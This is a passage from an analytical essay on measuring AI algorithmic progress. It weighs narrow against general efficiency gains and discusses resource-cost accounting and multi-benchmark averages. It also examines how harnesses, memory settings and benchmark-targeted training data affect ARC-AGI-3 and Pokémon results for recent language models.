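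The same method works for a technique that helps several tasks by different amounts. Each saving is weighted by its task's share of spending, so nobody has to decide whether the technique is general. Suppose 100 tasks each keep a 1% share of spending, and a technique makes one task 10 times as efficient and each of the others 10% more efficient. The overall gain is a factor of about 1.12, and four-fifths of it, measured in logarithms, comes from the other 99 tasks. If Go programs used a millionth of all AI computation, a 50-fold gain that worked only in Go would raise overall efficiency by about 0.0004%.

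Small weights can become large, though. NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* gives the example of energy, whose sales are normally around 2% of GDP. Oil's share rises when supply falls, so the usual weight understates the harm from a severe shortage. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* similarly compares US electricity production with Walmart. Each has sales of about 3% of GDP, but losing electricity would surely do more damage.

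A task on which AI progress is slow could become important in the same way. Suppose 99 of the 100 tasks become 100 times cheaper, and people still need the same amount of each. The remaining task now takes about half of all spending. A technique that doubles efficiency on that task alone would cut total spending by about a quarter, whereas it would have cut spending by only half a percent before the other tasks became cheaper.

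The main weakness of this approach is that it values tasks by current spending. A task that AI can't yet do has no spending, so a technique that first makes it possible gets a weight of zero, even though Hernandez and Brown think this kind of progress matters most. The weights also require a breakdown of computation by task, but companies often don't disclose even the total used to train a single model.

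### People and knowledge as costs

Even perfect weights would cover only computation. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, argue that AI researchers pay too much attention to performance and should account for everything a system needs. Besides computation, they list data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, network facilities, time and "manipulation", by which they mean hands-on human effort such as teaching a robot. In the simplest case, a system's value to a user is

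benefit from its performance − the sum of the costs of its resources

Users weigh performance against resources differently. A large company may welcome a small improvement that takes far more computation, while a student would have no use for it. When there is no agreed way to weigh these factors, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues look for the Pareto front. A system is on the front if no other system is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

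One analysis compared DeepMind's Go programs on playing strength, computation and reliance on people, measured by the rating of the human players a program had learned from. A program is on the Pareto front if no other program beats it on one of these measures without doing worse on another. AlphaGo Fan, an early version, is not on the front because AlphaGo Zero played better with less computation and no human games. AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated Lee Sedol, is on the front with AlphaGo Zero. Since AlphaGo Zero was stronger and used no human games, AlphaGo Lee's estimated computation must be lower.

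Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call AlphaZero a breakthrough because it could learn several games, even though it is not on the Pareto front in their chart. The chart had no axis for generality. If it had included one for the number of games a program could learn, AlphaZero would have been on the front too.

Their approach to costs, which separates the cost of developing a system from the cost of adapting it to each new use, offers a way to include generality. Suppose a specialized program costs 10 units to develop and 10 more for each game, while a general one costs 50 to develop and 1 for each game. The specialized program is cheaper for one game, at 20 units against 51, but more expensive for ten, at 110 against 60. As the number of games grows, development adds less to the average cost per game, which approaches 10 for the specialized program and 1 for the general one.

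Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that AlphaGo's handmade features, such as counts of liberties, take no extra work to reuse in another game of Go but might take a lot of work to replace in a different game. A narrow technique can therefore suit someone who cares about one game but be a poor choice for someone who cares about many. A compute-equivalent gain leaves out the work of replacing the technique.

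Missing data limit this approach. All five DeepMind papers or versions that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reviewed accounted only partly for the knowledge they used, so the comparison leaves knowledge out. The ranking of the human players a program learned from also doesn't measure how long its programmers worked. And a forecaster who needs one growth rate for effective compute can't get it from a list of separate inputs without deciding how much weight to give each.

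### Measuring many tasks at once

Another response to narrow gains is to measure progress on so many tasks that no single trick matters much. Dorner did this with 57 Atari games, using published training curves to find how many frames of play each program needed to reach a given median score. The number of frames needed to match DQN halved about every 11 months. With stronger programs as the target, the estimated halving times ranged from 10 to 18 months.

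Using the median limits the effect of isolated tricks. The median of 57 game scores is the 29th in order, so a technique that triples the score in one game barely affects it. But a program could also fail completely at the 28 hardest games without affecting the median. Dorner notes that some later breakthroughs came from researchers who aimed for at least human-level scores in all 57 games, and such progress may not show up in the median.

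Gains across many games can still be narrow if they come from tuning a program's settings. Researchers improved the sample efficiency of Rainbow, an existing Atari program, more than tenfold on a subset of the games just by changing its hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. The new settings made the program update its network more often for each frame. Dorner warns that such settings, unlike insights, often don't transfer to new situations.

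Those settings also show why a saving in frames is not a compute-equivalent gain. One tuned version used 32 times as much computation per frame. If it needed a tenth as many frames, it would still have used about three times as much computation in total. This trade makes sense in robotics, where experience is slow and expensive to collect, but not where computation is the main expense.

Rates also varied widely between tasks. In simulated robot control, Dorner found doubling times from 4 to 24 months, depending on the task, the target score and whether the program saw images or exact positions. If one of the fastest trends continued, a program would learn to walk from a single frame within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible. Dorner chose popular tasks, which probably biased the sample toward tasks with sustained progress, and adding more popular tasks would not remove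 that bias.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers a much wider range of tasks, with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

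To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers measured how capability rises with training computation within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. Among the leading models, capability rose by 0.297 a year beyond what extra computation could explain. Efficiency therefore improved each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

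If a fifth of that unexplained rise came from work that helped only on the benchmarks, the gain would fall from 6 times a year to about 4. The choice of Llama family makes a larger difference. The two older families imply gains of 4 and 5 times a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. The estimates range from 1 to 50 with statistical uncertainty included.

The statistical model also shows where AI systems are specialized. Claude models did better than predicted on a test of fixing real software and worse on one that involves recognizing places from images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. But this check works only when companies specialize in different things. If every company tunes its models for the same benchmarks, the improvement will appear in the statistical model as higher capability or as a change in the benchmarks' slopes.

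Averaging across benchmarks dilutes narrow gains but doesn't remove them. Suppose general methods save a factor of 2 on each of ten benchmarks, and a special trick saves a further factor of 8 on one of them. The geometric mean of the gains is about 2.5, close to the general gain of 2. But if each benchmark has its own eightfold trick, the mean is 16, and it would still be 16 with a thousand such benchmarks. Adding tasks makes the average less sensitive to any one trick, but it can't correct for people developing special tricks for every task in the set.

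Testing on tasks that developers haven't worked on is a better way to remove narrow gains. If general methods still save a factor of 2 on those tasks, the estimate will include that saving but not the eightfold saving from game-specific tricks. The tasks must be new or secret, and they stop being useful once developers start to optimize for them.

The choice of benchmarks also determines how much each kind of task counts. The Rosetta Stone researchers acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. Their collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and its weights are not based on how much people use AI for each kind of work. The researchers suggest that users of the method give more weight to the benchmarks most relevant to them, which would bring the weights closer to actual use.

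### Choosing a rule for the question

These rules often give different answers because they suit different questions. KataGo's 50-fold gain could count in any of the following ways:

| Question | Rule | How KataGo's factor of 50 counts |
|---|---|---|
| How much cheaper is it to train a strong Go program? | Count the whole gain | 50 |
| How much computation will a language-model developer save? | Exclude techniques that have not saved computation in language models | 1, until someone measures a saving |
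| How much might similar research save on a task nobody has measured? | Discount | About 7, if half the gain carries over in logarithms |
| How much more can the world's AI computation do in its present uses? | Weight by spending | Barely above 1 |
| Is this the best method for someone with little data, money or expertise? | Report several dimensions | 50, alongside the cost in labour and Go knowledge |
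| How quickly is AI improving across many tasks? | Average over tasks, including some that developers have not worked on | One result among many |
| How hard are efficiency gains to find? | Count narrow gains and the effort behind them | 50, compared with the work it took |

The exclusion rule is the best starting point for forecasts of language models, because researchers can measure those models directly. If a method from Go helps a language model, the saving will already be in the language-model data. A discount is more useful for tasks with no measurements of their own, such as those AI can't yet do.

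Barnett and the commenter who replied to him were partly answering different questions. Barnett wanted to know how fast methods improve for AI in general, and a trick that helps only on ImageNet shouldn't count toward that rate. The commenter was describing how a particular task becomes cheap enough to automate, and for that a narrow saving matters as much as a general one of the same size.

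## Task-specific engineering around today's general models

Testing on unfamiliar tasks is a good way to avoid counting narrow gains as general ones, but it is hard to keep people from preparing for those tasks. A single language model can now play dozens of games, but anyone who wants it to do well in a particular game can still add knowledge of that game to its training data or its harness. The harness is the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The score then combines the model's ability with other people's work, much as KataGo's factor of 50 combined general methods with facts about Go.

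### Scoring unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test meant to measure only the model's share. The foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It has 135 small turn-based games, 25 of them public. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no rules or stated goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

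The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another. They asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

Scores depend on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, it scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. The baseline is roughly the median among the first-time players who finished the level. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and a model finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions. Its score is

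(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%

The score doesn't count reasoning between actions, so a model can use any amount of computation on each move. The score therefore resembles Dorner's count of Atari frames more than a compute-equivalent gain.

At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### Preparation that the main leaderboard excludes

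Developers can tune a system to the public games and then report its score on those games. To show how little such a score means, the foundation published a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Developers can also prepare a system for this type of game by training a model on similar artificial games or by writing strategies into a harness. This doesn't give the system answers to the hidden games, but its score on them still partly measures the developers' intelligence.

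The official leaderboard therefore uses hidden games. Every model gets the same short prompt, which states only that it is playing a game and should win, and no extra tools. The leaderboard is meant to measure what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, so the games must be new to developers as well as to models. Chollet argues in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that ordinary people solve these games without special help, so a truly general system should too.

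Harness results go on a separate community leaderboard. The foundation still expects the most general ideas from harnesses to end up inside models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

### A harness that worked in one game and failed in another

The foundation's main evidence against harnesses comes from a test before the launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then ran the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. Without a harness, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on the game BP35 and 0% on a variant of another, TR87. With a harness from Duke University, it scored 97.1% on the TR87 variant but still 0% on BP35.

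TR87 is not one of the three games the researchers worked with. By the foundation's description, both games were new to them, so the harness transferred to one unseen game and not to the other. The Decoder instead presents this as success in a known game and failure in an unfamiliar one, and the foundation likewise concludes that gains in seen games don't carry over to unseen ones. Two games picked as examples, with no number of runs given, can't show how often the harness would transfer.

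The Duke team's later work covers more games. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with about 30 lines of instructions. The harness logs every observation and action, and the model searches the log by writing code. Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% across all 25 public games with this harness. The team already knew those games, but its instructions contain only general advice, such as that most games limit the number of steps.

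The same harness reached 97.4% with Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, and a larger allowance of actions, counting the better result where the team ran a game twice. A zero in any of the 25 games would have limited the average to 96%, so a general harness with a stronger model could score above zero on BP35.

### Deciding whether a harness is general

People can disagree about generality even when they can read all the code. On the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, the company Symbolica (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games with the company's harness, compared with 0.25% without it. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, posted by lairv, one comment relayed the developers' claim that the harness wasn't specific to the test. An account in Chollet's name replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to the prompts.

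Reading a harness's prompts can show whether it contains advice about these games, but not how much of a gain would carry over to other tasks. Fox and colleagues tested their harness on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single attempt can take more than 10,000 actions. Their agents played the same dungeon five times in a row.

| Model | Best NetHack score without the log | With the log |
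|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 13.5% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1% | 11.3% |

These are averages over 10 or 15 series of five attempts. The NetHack instructions included game-specific advice, such as when to pray, but the agents without the log received it too, so the log itself seems to account for most of the difference. In ARC-AGI-3, the log raised the score of an otherwise similar coding agent by an average of 18 points. This is good evidence of a transferable gain, although the results are scores, not savings in computation.

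The log helped more in some games than in others. In one maze game, where the player moves two blocks at once, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 34.2% to 100%. In games where the current board shows most of the information the agent needs, the agent did well with or without the log. A log is a general tool, but it helps more when a task requires information from earlier steps.

### Two settings and a tripled score

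According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

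OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Together they raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9, and cut output tokens to about a sixth. The better-known score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from hidden games, so it isn't the baseline for the 38.3%.

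The token count is a better measure of the efficiency gain than the tripled score, because the scoring formula squares the ratio of actions and the model also finished more levels. The old setup would presumably have needed even more output to reach 38.3%, if it could get there at all, so the reduction in output at that score was probably more than sixfold. This reduction applies only to running the model, since its training did not change.

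Retained reasoning differs from a game-specific hint because the model worked it out itself. If a person writes into the harness that a shrinking bar is a timer, that person has solved part of the game for the model. The human testers could remember their earlier moves and ideas, so wiping the model's reasoning after each action made the comparison with people less equal.

The foundation left out such settings to keep the comparison between companies fair. According to The Decoder, it replied that official scores use one standardized approach without provider-specific features. If each company used its own memory system, the ranking would compare memory systems as well as models.

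According to the software company Noqta, Chollet later proposed a different rule, which would exclude harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow "general-purpose API settings available to all API users". An API is the interface through which customers' programs use a model. The rule is easy to apply, and it makes sense because a company has little reason to sell a setting that helps only with puzzle games. Both of OpenAI's settings would be allowed under this rule.

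### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

In September 2026, the foundation published results for OpenAI's next model both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are the scores and costs on the 55 hidden games used for testing commercial models:

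| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The usual summary, that Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, uses its best result in each column. When effort is held constant, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at one level and from 54.8% to 99.9% at another. The small differences within the last column mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run.

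Preserving Astra's reasoning improved its score more than raising the effort setting did. With the adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher at the lowest effort setting than it did with the standard harness at maximum effort, and runs with the adapter cost less at every setting. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

These results also allow a rough estimate of the efficiency gain. Across the public and hidden games that both harnesses solved at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, about a twofold gain. The estimate leaves out every game that Astra solved only with the adapter, where the standard harness might have needed far more computation or failed with any amount. Hernandez and Brown had the same difficulty with capabilities that no earlier system had reached.

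As with KataGo's gain, the split of credit between model and memory can depend on which change is counted first. At maximum effort in the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September. If the harness stayed the same, the new model added 55 points, and the adapter then added 36. A split that doesn't depend on this order would also require GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the adapter on the hidden games. Its 38.3% can't be used because it comes from the public games.

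Codex users already had both settings before ARC Prize reported scores with them, so a forecaster who compared July's standard score with September's adapter score would mistake a change in testing for two months of progress in AI.

The foundation now reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model works with the memory features its developer designed for it. The adapter score is more relevant for estimating effective compute in actual use, since paying customers can use those features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter by December, so that score can't rise any further on this version of the test.

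### When the model writes the trick

Astra also invented game-specific techniques while playing. In the scored runs, its notes used a compact shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. In a separate experiment with the PRO-LONG harness, where it could run code, it wrote small libraries of programs for individual games. For tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened.

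A program that predicts patrols in tu93 is as narrow as a chess endgame table. The ability to write that program applies much more widely, as does the procedure for building endgame tables. Nobody at OpenAI or Duke wrote the solver, so the credit belongs to the model and whatever training taught it to program. The run also includes the computation used to write the solver, whereas no count of computation included the work of the people who prepared Deep Blue's opening book.

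If someone saves the solver and supplies it at the start of the next run, the credit changes because the solver is now prepared knowledge. The second run will look more efficient than the first even though the model is the same. Fox and colleagues avoided this in their ARC-AGI-3 experiments by starting every game with an empty workspace.

The tools also account for some of the PRO-LONG results. ARC Prize points out that its human testers could not run code, so the results measure the model and its tools together. In an ablation by Fox and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read the log. Text search raised this to 27.2%, running Python to 38.3%, and writing and editing files to 41.2%.

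Detailed human instructions added much less. Another harness, WorldModeler, gives the model about 600 lines of instructions for building and updating a simulation of each game. It scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, four points more than PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. WorldModeler's score comes from one run per game, and results varied considerably between runs, so chance may explain much of the gap. GPT-5.5 also sometimes built simulations without being told to. In the two-block maze, it wrote one and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves.

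Tufa Labs, which won a mid-competition prize for open-source entries in June, found that handmade tools hurt its small model. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better base models and letting the model see images of the board. General-purpose agent software has also done well. NVIDIA raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with its own agent system, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with a toolkit that developers use for ordinary products.

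Smaller models still seem to need a lot of engineering. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard while running on a single graphics processor. As its agents played, they saved the rules they had confirmed, the hypotheses they had rejected and scripts they could reuse. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, not to any one component.

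### From custom tools to screenshots in Pokémon

Work on Pokémon has made the same move away from handmade help over a longer period. In 2025, developers who streamed language models playing the games often gave the models route-finding tools and information read directly from the game's memory. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a replacement harness that began with no handmade tools or Pokémon-specific guidance. The model wrote its own notes and reusable routines, and a second model call periodically reread the record and corrected them. In Pokémon Red and Emerald, this harness reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a handmade one.

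Karten's team then tried it on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and compared it with Hermes, another self-improving agent using the same model.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, relative to human baseline | 1.48× | 15.30× |
| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |

Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness but scored lower because it used far more actions. It kept writing similar programs and throwing them away, whereas 62% of Continual Harness's actions came from routines it had saved. Continual Harness worked outside Pokémon, but the team made three changes to suit ARC-AGI-3, so the result doesn't show how the original version would have done. The two agents also had different limits on their actions.

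By 2026, stronger models could finish a Pokémon game with little more than screenshots. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed this way, and Anthropic, as quoted by Strands Agents, describes Fable 5's setup for the same game as a "minimal, vision-only harness". Like the step from AlphaGo to MuZero, this reduced the game knowledge that people had to supply. Comparing these runs with earlier ones doesn't give an efficiency factor, because the models, games and harnesses all changed.

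Pokémon is also a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar situations. Many guides to the game are online, and the models have probably trained on some of them. They may therefore have some of the game knowledge that a harness would otherwise have to supply.

### Training data aimed at the test

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho suspects that better data explains much of the measured progress in language models. He draws on Beren Millidge's argument that developers have replaced raw web text with heavily processed and often artificial data, much of it aimed at tasks they want models to do well. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. An efficiency estimate based on a benchmark doesn't distinguish between gains from cleaner text, which may help with almost every task, and gains from exercises that imitate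 the benchmark, which may help with little else.

Efficiency estimates can also miss computation that went into producing the training data. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. That is a 33-fold gain if BERT's own training isn't counted, but training both models took 103% of the original computation. The method saves computation for a developer who already has the larger model, but it doesn't reduce what the first model of that quality needs. Ho isn't sure that data explains the whole trend, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained this way still found very fast progress.

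The foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles. The model received the puzzles as numbers that represent colours, and the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. Even so, the foundation found that the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. This is strong evidence that its training data included ARC material, though not necessarily the hidden puzzles, since the colour code also appears in public ones.

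A developer could raise a model's score a lot without leaked answers by having it generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. The training loop is a general method, much like the problem-setting version of self-play, but here it would produce skill at one kind of puzzle. Excluding harnesses from a leaderboard doesn't remove what a model has learned this way.

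ARC Prize tries to detect this by comparing scores on public and hidden games. The comparison requires knowing which set is harder, but ARC Prize called the public games easier in its April 2026 paper, and in its later testing policy called them harder than the hidden games used for commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on the public games could therefore be due to either the games' difficulty or the model's training.

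There is also evidence that models generalize beyond what they trained on. OpenAI points to a video in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, wins a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is modest evidence, because it is one success in a sequel to a well-known game. The improvement in Opus 4.6 is more convincing. The foundation tested that model at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, before most of the games were public, so its later average of 42.4% with a general harness can't come from having trained on them.

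Familiarity with other games doesn't always help. In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept returning to ideas from Tetris, Frogger and Pong, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Ho thinks that tuning to benchmarks should lower estimates of software progress only slightly, because models generalize to some extent, though he wishes he could be more precise. That seems reasonable for averages across many benchmarks, but the correction could be much larger for a single one. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their training data resembles the test.
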